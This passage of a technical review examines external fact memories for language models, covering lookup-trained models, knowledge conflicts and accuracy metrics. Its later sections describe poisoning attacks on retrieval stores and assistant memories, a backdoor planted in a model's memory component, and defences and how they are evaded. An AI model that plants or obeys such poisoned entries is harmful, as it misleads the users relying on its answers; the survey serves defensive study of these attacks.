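so the number of weights must grow in proportion to the number of facts. In their experiments each person had one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations, which comes to 7.8 bits per fact on average. They trained tiny transformers, with 2,000 to 600,000 weights, to recite such tables. The smallest model that got 95% of a table right needed about 8 more weights for each added fact. That is roughly one bit per weight, less than the 2 to 3.6 bits that other researchers have measured. Patterns made memorising cheaper. When members of a family shared a birthplace, an address and an occupation, smaller models were enough.

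Looking facts up avoids this problem. Houliston and colleagues prove that a transformer with at most eight layers can answer questions about any table of this kind if it can query a database. It recognises the attribute from the wording of the question, copies the name into a query, and copies the reply into its answer. Its size depends on the number of attributes, but not on the number of people.

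The proof assumes that the database always returns the right value, so it leaves out the problem of searching large fact memories. It also shows only that suitable weights exist, and training might not find them. In the experiments training did find them, but only when the table was large enough. With fewer than about 1,000 facts, the models memorised the table even though they had a database, and on a new table they did worse than a model that gives the same answer every time. With more facts, they learned the general rule for writing queries, and the model size they needed stopped growing.

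In *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory* (ICLR 2026), Houliston and colleagues also fine-tuned existing models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters on up to 50,000 invented facts. Memorising the facts lowered the models' scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, and the smallest models' scores fell most. Teaching the same models to query a database took fewer than 20 training steps and left their scores almost unchanged.

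Some facts appear far more often than others in real text. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that, in such text, the share of a topic's facts that a model recalls grows as a power of its parameter count. The exponent is smaller when popularity drops more steeply from common facts to rare ones. Lookup should therefore help most with rare facts.

### Leaving the facts out of the training loss

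*Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) described the first of the Cornell models. The final version (2026) changed "Large" in the title to "Limited", because the aim is to limit what the weights hold.

The researchers first had GPT-4o mark the facts in a small set of passages. Because GPT-4o had access to the whole passage, it sometimes wrote a query that nobody could have written from the preceding text alone. To remove these, the researchers briefly trained a second model and threw out the 10% of queries that it predicted least well. They then trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on the remaining examples and used it to mark the facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

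Take the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769". Just before the date, the annotating model inserts a query, (Napoleon, birth date), and the reply to it. The date now appears twice, first as the reply and then in the original sentence. Training minimises

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to token $x_t$ after reading the tokens before it. The switch $m_t$ is 0 for the tokens of the reply and for the marker that closes it, and 1 for everything else. The model therefore gains nothing from knowing the reply in advance. It still has to predict the date in the sentence itself, but by then the reply is in its context and it only has to copy. It also has to predict the query, which it can usually work out from the text so far.

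The marked facts also become the database, which holds 54.6 million triples. Memorising them would take about 440 million weights at eight weights per fact, but the models trained from scratch to use them have between 124 and 382 million.

When the trained model writes a query, a program compares the query's embedding with those of the stored triples and returns the value of the closest one. If the closest is too different, the program returns "unknown". The match has to be approximate because the annotating model named relations freely, so "birth date" in one article may be "birthday" in another. The store has 8.5 million different relations. Forcing the largest model to write only queries that exist in the store lowered the share of true statements in its biographies from 31.9% to 23.5%.

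### What the first model gained

Zhao and colleagues compared each model with an ordinary one of the same design, trained on the same text without queries. One measure was perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Here $T$ contains only the tokens of the original text, so queries and replies don't count. On Wikipedia articles kept out of training, lookups reduced perplexity from 14.1 to 11.8 for the smallest model and from 7.7 to 6.3 for the largest. With perfect replies, the largest model would have reached 5.2.

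The measure makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the test put lookups where the annotating model had marked facts, so the tested model did not have to identify where one was needed. The measure also left out the query's tokens. When Zhao and colleagues counted them, with lookups returning correct replies, the largest model's perplexity was 6.1, still well below 7.7.

They also measured factual accuracy in three ways. FActScore splits a generated biography into single claims and gives the percentage that a trusted source supports. T-REx tests whether a model can complete a factual sentence. The PopQA questions, rewritten here as sentences to complete, cover 1,399 little-known subjects.

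| Model | Parameters | FActScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 382 million | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
| Limited memory | 382 million | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
| Limited memory, database off | 382 million | 12.8 | 38.5 | – |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 40.3 | 67.3 | 29.4 |

With its database, the small model came close to a model 18 times its size on two tests and far outscored it on little-known subjects. But about two thirds of the claims in its biographies had no support. With the database switched off, it did worse than the ordinary model on T-REx, so it had memorised less. It had still memorised some facts, though some of its remaining 38.5% score probably comes from guessing, since a sentence about an Indian film writer, for example, narrows down the possible endings.

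Ordinary retrieval beat a limited memory model on one test but did worse on two others. Zhao and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-2, with 355 million parameters, four Wikipedia passages per question. It scored 75.8% on T-REx, against 58.7% for a limited memory model of the same size, because the T-REx sentences come from Wikipedia and the search could find the exact sentence to be completed. The limited memory model scored higher on PopQA, by 52.0% to 37.5%, and on biographies, by 23.9% to 20.1%.

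A model can also chain lookups, which KBLaM was not trained to do. After training on 5,334 questions that each need several linked facts, the 382-million-parameter model correctly answered 69.6% of 1,000 new questions from an edited database. The database came from the benchmark itself, so it contained every fact the questions needed.

These gains require more computation. Marking the facts took 1.5 times as much computation as training an ordinary model of this size. Training on the longer text then took 1.7 times as much as ordinary training, and the finished model took 2.2 times as long per token as an ordinary one.

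### Forgetting by deletion

If a fact is only in the database, deleting the entry should make the model forget it. Zhao and colleagues tested this with TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors. The model has to forget 5% of the questions and remember the rest. TOFU then compares this model with one that never saw the forgotten part. The forgetting has failed if a statistical test finds a difference between the two, with a p-value below 0.05.

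This test used an existing 1-billion-parameter Llama model with limited memory training. Deleting the entries gave a p-value of 0.31, and the model's score for general usefulness did not fall. The best rival method, NPO, adjusts the weights to steer the model away from the unwanted answers. It gave a p-value of 0.14, but usefulness fell from 0.60 to 0.45. With a variant of NPO, usefulness stayed at 0.58, but the model forgot almost nothing.

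Deletion is easy in TOFU because GPT-4o had marked the facts about every author and the researchers knew which entries belonged to which author. In a real corpus, a fact about a person may also appear in a sentence that the annotating model failed to mark, and training then puts it into the weights as usual.

### Asking with a hidden state

A triple needs a subject and a named relation, and a written query has to match both. In *CO-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed both requirements with a continuous-query limited memory language model (Co-LMLM), which stores pieces of ordinary text and searches for them with a vector.

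When asked who wrote the novel *Smoke*, the model begins its answer with a special token that triggers a fact lookup. A program uses the model's last-layer hidden state at that token as the query and finds the closest stored key by nearest-neighbour search. It copies the text paired with that key, "Lisa Unger", into the context and adds a closing marker. The model then continues its answer by writing "Lisa Unger". If no key is similar enough, the model continues without a retrieved fact and relies on its weights.

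The hidden state can reflect all the preceding text, whereas a written query contains only a few words. To test how much this matters, Feldman and colleagues trained a variant that writes a question before each lookup. It answered 7.5% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified correctly, compared with 21.7% for Co-LMLM. It also took 13 times as long to form each query, because the question had about 13 tokens and Co-LMLM needs only one.

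The fact still enters the model as text, much as it does in RAG. But it enters alone, at the point where the model needs it. If an answer has $C$ tokens of its own and makes $K$ lookups that return $L$ tokens each, the context grows to

$$C + K(L + 2)$$

tokens, where the 2 is for the markers. A biography of 250 tokens with 20 lookups of 4 tokens each takes up 370. The number of facts in the store does not appear in the formula. The main store has about 240 million entries, and writing them all into a prompt as 27-token sentences would take 6.5 billion tokens.

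This also avoids two weaknesses of KBLaM, because the model can copy a name or a number exactly and a large store cannot draw attention away from the question. However, the program returns only one entry, so the right one has to rank first.

### Training the query

Nothing in next-word prediction would make the hidden state at a lookup token a good search query, so Co-LMLM has a second training objective. Each marked fact in the training text comes with a question that the fact answers, such as "When was Stefan Gierowski born?" The model reads the document and produces a vector $f_i$ at the point where the fact is about to appear. It reads the question separately and produces a vector $q_i$ at its end. Training then minimises

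$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(f_i \cdot q_i / \tau)}{\sum_k \exp(f_i \cdot q_k / \tau)}$$

where the sum runs over all the questions in the current batch and $\tau$ is 0.07. This is a contrastive loss. It falls when $f_i$ moves closer to its own question and further from the others. Suppose $f_i$ has a similarity of 0.8 with its own question and 0.5 with each of 100 others. The fraction is then 42%. Raising the first similarity to 0.9 brings it to 75%. A second term does the same in the other direction, from questions to facts, and the whole contrastive loss counts for a quarter as much as next-word prediction.

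The questions are needed only in training, and the keys in the finished store are the vectors $f$ from the documents. Two articles may introduce the same birth date in different words, but training pulls the vectors at both positions towards nearly the same question, and so towards each other. When the model later writes a third text about Gierowski, its hidden state should be close to both vectors.

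### Turning a corpus into a store

Feldman and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro mark facts and write questions for 60,000 documents. Doing the same for a whole corpus would have cost too much, so they used these examples to train two small models, one to mark where each fact begins and ends and the other to write the questions. After training Co-LMLM on the annotated text, they ran it over the corpus once more and saved a key and a value for each marked fact. The key is the model's hidden state, and the value is the text of the fact.

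Wikipedia gave about 240 million entries, compared with about 145 million in a triple-based store from the same articles. Some facts don't fit a triple well. For example, the instructions to Gemini include the fact that the writer Darcy Frey "spent nine months with the Abraham Lincoln High School basketball team", and few databases would have a relation for that. A text span can also be a date or a number, which FILM's store could not hold. According to Haas and colleagues, dates and numbers make up 41% of the answers in SimpleQA Verified. Part of the difference in size is repetition, though, because a fact that ten articles mention gets ten entries.

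Adding web pages from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational text, brought the store to 2.2 billion entries. Feldman and colleagues had to compress the keys to 96 bytes each to fit them in memory. The compressed keys still take up about 211 gigabytes, while the weights of the 360-million-parameter model take up less than one.

The small models make mistakes. Feldman and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 check 790 annotations from 25 Wikipedia articles, and personally examined several of the articles. The fact-marking model had missed only 19 of 723 facts, but just 76% of the annotations were fully correct. The most common error was marking something that was not a fact worth looking up, which teaches the model being trained to search at the wrong moments. A marked span can also be too narrow, so that a lookup would return "25" instead of "25 medals".

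Some of the faulty questions train the model to memorise facts in its weights. An article on the botanist Arun Kumar Sharma says that he became an assistant lecturer in 1948 and, later in the text, that he became a reader in 1962. The question for the first fact was which position he held before becoming a reader. The model has not yet read about the later post at that point, so its hidden state can match the question well only if it has memorised that he became a reader. Errors of this kind made up 8.5% of the faulty annotations. Nobody has trained a model on cleaner annotations to measure how much all the faulty ones reduce accuracy.

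Each span is copied exactly from a document, so the annotation step cannot introduce a made-up value, whereas a model that writes triples can. An editor can also trace each entry to its source.

### What the SimpleQA Verified score compares

A Co-LMLM model with 360 million parameters answered 21.7% of SimpleQA Verified questions correctly. According to Feldman and colleagues, this score is level with that of gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and above that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the public leaderboard.

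The larger models answered without search, while Co-LMLM had a store of 240 million entries from Wikipedia. With the store switched off, Co-LMLM scored 0.5%. The result therefore shows that a tiny model can use a store, but not that it has memorised more facts than a large one. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* had already attributed gpt-4o-mini's weak performance on the original version of the test to its size, since small models contain less knowledge about the world.

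The choice of questions widens the gap. Haas and colleagues selected some of them because they were hard for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which puts closely related models at a disadvantage but doesn't affect a store. Claude models have also tended to decline questions on this test, which lowers their score because Feldman and colleagues measure the share of all questions answered correctly. A score of 21.7% is low by current standards, given that Gemini 3 Pro reached 72.1% from its weights alone.

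Comparisons between models of the same size are more informative. All the models in this table have 360 million parameters and were trained on the same 90 billion tokens of web text, with some Wikipedia at the end for Co-LMLM. "RAG" means that a word-matching search added four passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia to the prompt. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified | T-REx |
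|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 |
| Ordinary, with RAG | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
| Co-LMLM, store off | 9.2 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 33.3 |
| Co-LMLM, lookup forced | 43.3 | 53.3 | 27.6 | 59.3 |
| Co-LMLM, with RAG | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 86.5 |

Plain retrieval raised the ordinary model's score on SimpleQA Verified from 1.3% to 15.3%. Most of the gain therefore comes from having any source of facts, and the special training adds about six points. SmolLM2, a publicly available model of the same size, reached 17.9% with the same search. The search was a simple form of RAG over an old copy of Wikipedia, and a better one would probably narrow the gap further. RAG beat Co-LMLM on TriviaQA and T-REx.

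Co-LMLM did much better than a triple-based model of the same size when both were trained only on Wikipedia, scoring 21.2% against 5.6% on SimpleQA Verified and 46.5% against 26.6% on PopQA. However, the original triple-based model scored 50.8% on the same PopQA questions when Zhao and colleagues rewrote them as sentences to complete, whereas Feldman and colleagues asked them as questions. Much of the apparent advantage of free text may be that Co-LMLM is better at answering questions without having been trained to do so.

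Lookups also lowered perplexity, from 14.0 to 10.5 for the 360-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, on Simple English Wikipedia articles whose facts the store should mostly contain. The larger store of 2.2 billion entries hardly changed perplexity on these articles, so having nine times as many entries did little harm to the search. On web pages kept out of training, the larger store lowered perplexity substantially. But Feldman and colleagues measured only perplexity with the larger store. The scores in the table all come from the store of 240 million Wikipedia entries, so it is unknown how many questions the model would answer correctly with 2.2 billion.

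### Where lookups go wrong

Feldman and colleagues checked 100 PopQA answers by hand. Of the 45 wrong answers, 32 came from retrieving the wrong text and 12 from never querying for the right fact. In the remaining case, the model retrieved the answer but didn't use it. Training on copied facts evidently teaches a model to rely on what it retrieves, and most of the errors again come from the search.

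Some of the wrong retrievals came from ambiguous questions. When asked who wrote *Rage*, the model retrieved Bob Woodward, who did write a book of that name, but the expected answer was Jonathan Kellerman. Other errors show that a vector can match the wrong part of a question. When asked who directed the film *The Photo*, the model retrieved a cinematographer and then described a photography magazine.

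The missed lookups are a different problem. When asked for the screenwriter of *Mary's Ankle*, the model looked up the film's year, genre and director while it wrote, but not its screenwriter. Forcing a lookup before the first word fixes this case. Across all 1,399 PopQA questions, forcing a lookup corrected 101 answers and made 63 correct answers wrong.

It is unclear how much of this would carry over to large models. The largest model that either team trained from scratch has 382 million parameters. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) found that, on seven of nine tests, adding retrieval to ordinary models produced larger gains for smaller models and for models with less training per parameter. Size alone helps with popular facts, most of which a large model has already memorised. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters and no store, scored 45.1% on TriviaQA, above Co-LMLM's 36.9%. But it scored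 only 2.1% on SimpleQA Verified, so a store can still supply obscure facts that a model several times larger has not memorised.

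## What happens when a stored fact contradicts the model or is false?

Obscure facts seldom contradict anything in a model's weights, but corrections often do. Argentina won the men's football World Cup in 2022 and lost the 2026 final to Spain. A model trained before that final was trained on many texts that call Argentina the world champions. If an editor adds Spain's win to the model's prompt or store, the supplied fact and the weights favour different answers, which is called a knowledge conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the World Cup as an example of a conflict in which the supplied fact should override the weights. A planted false fact should not override them, but the model may be unable to tell the two cases apart.

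### When the question and the fact share a softmax

Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *TokenMem*, suggest that conflicts go wrong partly because of how attention divides its weight. A passage in the prompt shares one softmax with the question. Let $S_K$ be the sum of $e^{\text{score}}$ over the passage's tokens and $S_X$ the same sum over all the other tokens. The passage's share of the attention is then

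$$A = \frac{S_K}{S_K + S_X}$$

Suppose the passage has five tokens. One carries the new fact and scores 3, and the other four score 0, so $S_K$ is about 24. If the question has ten tokens that score 1 each, $S_X$ is about 27 and the passage gets 47% of the attention. If training has linked the question's words so strongly that they score 4 each, $S_X$ is about 546 and the passage gets 4%. KBLaM also uses one softmax for the facts and the question, but it had to keep the facts from outweighing the question.

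The proposed remedy gives the passage a separate attention channel with its own softmax, as RETRO does. In the example, the token with the new fact then gets 83% of that channel's weight, whether the question's tokens score 1 or 4.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Yu, Zheng and colleagues assume that the question's tokens score highest when the weights hold a strong answer, but they did not measure those scores. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, also cites experiments that found another cause, which a separate softmax would not prevent. In these experiments, feed-forward networks could overwrite a supplied fact with a memorised one.

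### How TokenMem works

TokenMem, which appeared in July 2026, adds a separate channel to a frozen model. It stores passages of ordinary text, and a nearest-neighbour search picks the one closest to the question. The frozen model reads this passage on its own, and the program saves the resulting vectors from every layer. When the model answers the question, each layer attends to the saved vectors and adds the result to its usual output:

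$$h_{\text{out}} = h + W_\beta\, \text{CrossAttn}(h, m)$$

Here $h$ is the layer's usual output, $m$ stands for the saved vectors, and $W_\beta$ is a learned gate matrix. The gate starts at zero, so the channel has no effect until training changes the gate. Training adjusts only the gates, which have 3 to 7 million weights in models with 4 to 14 billion.

The first phase of training uses 50,000 questions about recent news, each with a passage that contains the answer. The second phase adds counterfactual passages, which a language model wrote to support wrong answers to questions from school science and medical exams. One passage describes petrol engines as small nuclear reactors. Training rewards the model for giving the passage's answer even when it is false. The researchers then measured how often each model gave the passage's answer on test questions.

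| Model | False science passages followed: prompt | TokenMem | False medical passages followed: prompt | TokenMem | News accuracy: prompt | TokenMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.0% | 69.0% | 52.3% | 70.2% | 95.4% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.4% | 40.2% | 47.4% | 61.5% | 96.3% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19.1% | 83.5% | 47.6% | 84.6% | 96.6% | 88.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 25.6% | 41.2% | 45.4% | 27.6% | 91.7% | 69.2% |
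| OLMo-3-7B | 32.9% | 47.5% | 60.7% | 61.8% | 95.1% | 80.0% |

### What TokenMem's headline leaves out

The abstract's figures of 69–70% for TokenMem and 20–52% for the prompt are for Qwen3-4B alone, although the abstract gives them after mentioning five models. Qwen3-14B did even better, but OLMo barely improved on the medical passages and LLaMA got worse on them.

All five models also became less accurate on ordinary news questions, where the passage was right. Qwen3-4B lost 10 points and LLaMA lost more than 22. On ordinary medical exam questions, LLaMA scored 54.7% with TokenMem, lower than the 68.8% it scored with no passage.

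The comparison with the prompt is uneven. The researchers compressed each passage to 64 tokens before putting it in the prompt, but gave TokenMem up to 256 tokens. The counterfactual passages have 150 to 200 words, so the compression removed most of their text. TokenMem had also trained on counterfactual passages of the same two kinds, while the prompt baseline had no training.

This second phase of training matters more than the separate channel. When the researchers left it out, Qwen3-8B followed only 2.4% of the false science passages, compared with 19.4% when the passages were in the prompt. With no passage, it gave the same false answers 0.6% of the time. The separate softmax by itself therefore did almost nothing to make the model follow false passages. A fairer test would also train a model to follow counterfactual passages in its prompt. Yu, Zheng and colleagues decided against this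 because they wanted to keep the model's weights frozen, so it is unclear how much of the gain needs a separate channel.

One result supports their explanation. TokenMem's advantage over putting facts in the prompt was largest on questions that all three Qwen models could answer from their weights, at 19.1 points for science and 15.7 for medicine. But the science figures are inconsistent, because the average advantage for that model over all the science questions was 20.8 points, and an average cannot be higher than the largest group's figure.

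### How often models resist a supplied fact

Yu, Zheng and colleagues also argue that larger models are less likely to follow supplied facts, but their own prompt scores stay at 19% to 20% as the Qwen models grow from 4 to 14 billion parameters. Fouilhé and colleagues give better evidence. They tested 31 models on six kinds of fact, using prompts that state a false answer, such as London for the capital of Poland, and then ask the question. Larger models kept the memorised answer more often, though model families differed widely. Small models sometimes followed the prompt because they had never learned the right answer.

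The wording of the question can matter more than the model's size. In Qwen3-14B, the rate of memorised answers changed by up to 95 percentage points between a plain question and a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". This may be partly because a model's weights can hold conflicting answers, which *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) calls intra-memory conflict. All 31 models followed a false claim more often when it appeared in a fluent passage instead of a bare statement. A figure such as TokenMem's 20% therefore depends heavily on how the researchers wrote the prompt.

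Larger and more recent models resist false statements in the prompt much less. Jeripity Venkata put one false sentence before each of 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. Without the sentence, they answered only 52% and 62% of the questions correctly, so they often had no correct memory to override. But on questions about the most popular third of the subjects, Claude still followed the false sentence 98.7% of the time.

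The models were less likely to switch to the answer in a contradicting sentence if they had already given their own before seeing it. In that case, Claude switched 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. For the most popular subjects, both switched only about 71% of the time.

The prompt instruction had the largest effect. When it was to use only the document, all five models in the study followed the false sentence every time. When it was to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 6% of the time and Claude 8%, but Llama 4 Maverick followed it 51% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%.

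The gap between 99% and TokenMem's 20% has several likely causes. TokenMem's models are small, its prompts contain compressed text, and its false claims contradict school science. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that models follow a passage less when it is less plausible, and a claim that a car is nuclear-powered is less plausible than one that names the wrong film director. A clear instruction may be enough to make a large current model use a correction, without a new attention channel.

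### Did the statement come from the store or the weights?

Pinter and Elhadad raise a different objection to models with external stores. Generated text can come from the weights, the store or a mixture of the two, even when they contradict each other, and a reader often cannot tell which. Pinter and Elhadad cite a test of GPT-3 on questions about recent events. The model often used the retrieved facts properly but also often gave outdated answers from its weights. Someone who finds such an error needs to know whether to correct an entry in the store or look for the fault in the model.

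Several systems answer the objection, to different degrees, by recording which entry they used. FILM answers it most directly, because a program can calculate how much the lookup and the model's own guess each contributed. In the earlier example about Darwin's birthplace, the store supplied 5.7 of the 5.85 points for "United Kingdom".

KBLaM's answers are harder to trace because the model reads a blend of facts at every layer. The SR-KI tests also suggest that a fact's attention weight at one layer is a poor guide to its effect on the answer. Wang and colleagues nonetheless list interpretability among KBLaM's advantages, since the attention weights show which facts the model read.

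With Co-LMLM, a reader can compare the answer with the retrieved text and follow the entry back to its source article. The reader can't do this for statements the model writes without a lookup. Even when a name in the answer matches the retrieved text, the model might have produced the same name from its weights without the entry.

A stronger test is to remove an entry and ask again. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) remove suspect retrieved passages, keep the others in the same order and check whether the false answer disappears. If it does, the model needed those passages; otherwise, the weights or another passage can support the answer without them. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) describes a method for tracing a wrong answer to the texts responsible for it.

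Pinter and Elhadad's objection is therefore much stronger against models that blend stored and memorised facts than against models that copy an entry and name it, although the copied entry may still be false.

### When the store is wrong

A model that follows its store also repeats the store's errors. TokenMem's 83.5% on Qwen3-14B is the rate at which the model gave false answers to science questions because a passage supported those answers. FILM's 54.5% in the fact-replacement test is also a rate of false answers. Yu, Zheng and colleagues reply that users authorise what goes into the memory, as they would with a database, and want the model to use it. The accuracy of the answers then depends on whoever controls the store.

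Some errors are accidental. A program may misread a document, or a true entry may go out of date. A store last updated in 2025 still lists Argentina as the world champions. A model trained after the 2026 final could have the right answer in its weights but give the wrong one because it follows the store. Dates on the entries would help a program find the ones that need checking.

Other false entries are deliberate. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) introduced an attack in which someone adds false texts to the collection that a RAG system searches. Five texts per question produced the attacker's answer 90% of the time, even in a collection of millions. A large collection gives little protection because the search returns only the few texts closest to the question.

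Correct texts on the same subject give some protection against false ones. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), attacks such as PoisonedRAG work only when the false texts retrieved outnumber the correct ones. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 attacks and 7 defences. On one set of questions, PoisonedRAG succeeded 62% of the time, but only 11% after the researchers added many more correct texts to the collection. The success rate of a newer attack, designed to work with a single text, fell from 88% to 50%.

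Fact memories usually lack this protection. A store of triples may hold only one entry for Darwin's birthplace, so if a false entry replaces it, no correct copy remains. Co-LMLM's store repeats popular facts, but each lookup returns only the closest entry. If that entry is false, the correct copies have no effect on the result.

Assistants that write their own memories are also vulnerable because a user's message can become an entry that affects later conversations. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found that a single false entry can have a lasting influence, and that assistants that write and retrieve memories more readily are easier to attack.

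### Checking entries against one another

Dahal and Xiong tested TrustRAG, a defence that compares the retrieved passages before the model relies on them. It filters out suspicious passages, then resolves conflicts among the rest. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model five passages per question and used a second model to judge whether each answer endorsed the false claim.

| Defence | Set 1 (HotpotQA): false answers per 100 questions | Set 2 (Natural Questions): false answers per 100 questions |
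|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 42 |
| TrustRAG | 11 | 7 |
| An instruction to be cautious | 61 | 55 |

These figures are for one planted passage. The instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence made the model endorse more false answers. Jeripity Venkata suggests telling models to check unverified sources against their own knowledge, but notes that nobody has tested this against an attacker. Even if the check works, a model that rejected everything that contradicts its weights would also reject correct updates, such as Spain's win.

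The way researchers count false answers can hide a defence's effect. When Dahal and Xiong searched the HotpotQA answers for the attacker's claim, they found it in 60 of 100 answers without the TrustRAG defence and 60 of 100 with it. But many of the answers with TrustRAG mentioned the claim only to question or reject it.

Another kind of detector looks for unusual search scores. It caught 59 of 60 answers containing the false claim when one of the five passages was planted. It caught none when all five were planted, because there were no ordinary passages for them to stand out from.

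Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, show that published tests can make such filters look better than they are. One filter missed 19% of planted passages in a standard test, but 76% after they removed a quirk in how the test's passages were written. In another test, the first stage of TrustRAG went from missing none to missing 83% after a change that left the false claims intact. That stage also rejected 24% of harmless documents on average. Of the 21 published evaluations they examined, 12 give no false-alarm rate, so readers cannot tell how many harmless documents those defences would reject.

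### Controlling who can add facts

A store can also reject entries from unknown sources. In *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026), a server computes a code for each new entry from its text, the session, the time and a secret key. Before the model reads an entry, a program checks the code and ignores the entry if the code doesn't match. In 15 scenarios based on company knowledge bases, this cut the success rate of attackers without the key from 93–100% to 0%. The system gave good answers to 90% of ordinary questions.

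The code proves where an entry came from, but not that it is true. An authorised user can still add a false fact or get a real one wrong. To guard against this, Sharma's system retrieves 20 entries and answers using 5 of them picked at random, repeating the random choice and the answer five times. A second model labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns an answer with the most common label.

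With one false entry among the 20, each sample of five has a 25% chance of including it. If every sample that includes it leads to a false answer, the chance that at least three of the five answers are false is

$$\sum_{i=3}^{5} \binom{5}{i} (0.25)^i (0.75)^{5-i} \approx 10.4\%$$

The measured rate was 8.0%. By the same formula, three false entries among the 20 raise the limit to 68%, so the method needs false entries to be rare. It also has to answer every question five times, and good answers to ordinary questions fell to 85%. The labelling is another weakness, because a model that can reliably identify malicious answers could discard them without a vote, and in normal use the model may be unable to identify the right answer.

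Another option is to check entries before storing them. *MEMSAD* (2026) reports that a small language model separated false entries from genuine ones perfectly on an artificial test set, but an attacker who rewords an entry may get past it. Having a language model rewrite each entry before storage made one known attack fail, but took about three seconds per entry. At that speed, rewriting Co-LMLM's 240 million entries one at a time would take about 23 years. Keeping private entries strictly separate from public content avoids much of this work. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a private store of this kind, and its search retrieved no planted text in tests on four datasets.

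### Attacks on vector memories

There appears to be no published test of planted entries in a KBLaM-style fact memory or in kNN-LM's store. Earlier security research on kNN-LM, such as *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models* (2023), concerned leaks of private text. Related work implies that planted entries are a risk, but the size of the risk is unknown. A false entry in KBLaM might have less effect than a false passage in a prompt, because KBLaM often fails to find entries in a large store. It might instead have more effect, because KBLaM's training on invented facts rewards it for using whatever the store contains.

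Attacks on related designs suggest that developers should protect the vectors as well as the text. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) planted hidden behaviour in a model by changing only its learned memory component. They showed that checking the model's files against a list signed by the publisher detects the change. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (2026) describes attacks on cached keys and values. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) presents a way to encrypt such a cache and reject altered entries, and the same method could probably protect a fact memory.

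KBLaM allows a simpler check, in which a program recomputes each triple's vectors and compares them with the stored ones. This would expose altered vectors but not false triples, so someone still has to check each fact before adding it.

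## Do fact memories make answers and longer texts more accurate?

A model can give wrong answers even when every fact in its store is true, because it may misread an entry, state it imprecisely or add to it. The measured error rate depends partly on how researchers score the answers. With 100 entries in the store, KBLaM scores lower than putting the facts in the prompt on one of the two measures that SR-KI's designers used, and much higher on the other.

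### What an accuracy score counts

Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to a reference answer. It catches every wrong digit, but it also rejects "the UK" when the reference is "United Kingdom", and it does not work for answers longer than a few words.

BERTScore measures similar wording. A language model turns each word of the answer into a vector $a_i$ and each word of the reference into a vector $r_j$. Each word then gets the similarity of its closest counterpart in the other text:

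$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j \cos(a_i, r_j), \qquad R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_i \cos(a_i, r_j), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the reference is "the dose is 50 mg" and the answer is "the dose is 500 mg". Four of the five words match. If the vectors for 50 and 500 have a similarity of 0.8, the answer scores 0.96, although a tenfold overdose could be fatal. A loose measure can also cause problems when it guides training. In *RING*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recite stored passages. They rewarded only literal overlap, observing that a reward for similar meaning can teach a model to produce similar but incorrect text.

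A third method is to have another model grade the answer. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 score KBLaM's longer answers from 0 to 5 for how well they fit the stored fact and how reasonable the rest was. One example they gave the grader is about a made-up app that "helps users to be more productive". An answer adding that the app helps people organise their tasks and manage their time gets 5, though neither detail is in the stored fact, while one adding that it helps them sleep better gets 3. This kind of grading rewards plausible additions, which is fine for an open-ended question but makes the score a poor measure of factual errors.

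For long texts, VeriScore splits the text into claims that can be checked and compares each one with the results of a Google search. If $s$ of a text's $c$ claims have support, then

$$P = \frac{s}{c}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{s}{K}, 1\right)$$

and the score is again $2PR/(P+R)$. The constant $K$ is the number of supported claims that earns full marks for recall. A text with 40 claims, 30 of them supported, scores 63 out of 100 if $K$ is 55. A text with only ten claims, all of them true, scores 31. So a cautious writer does badly on VeriScore, whereas FActScore, which reports only the share of supported claims, would give the second text a perfect mark.

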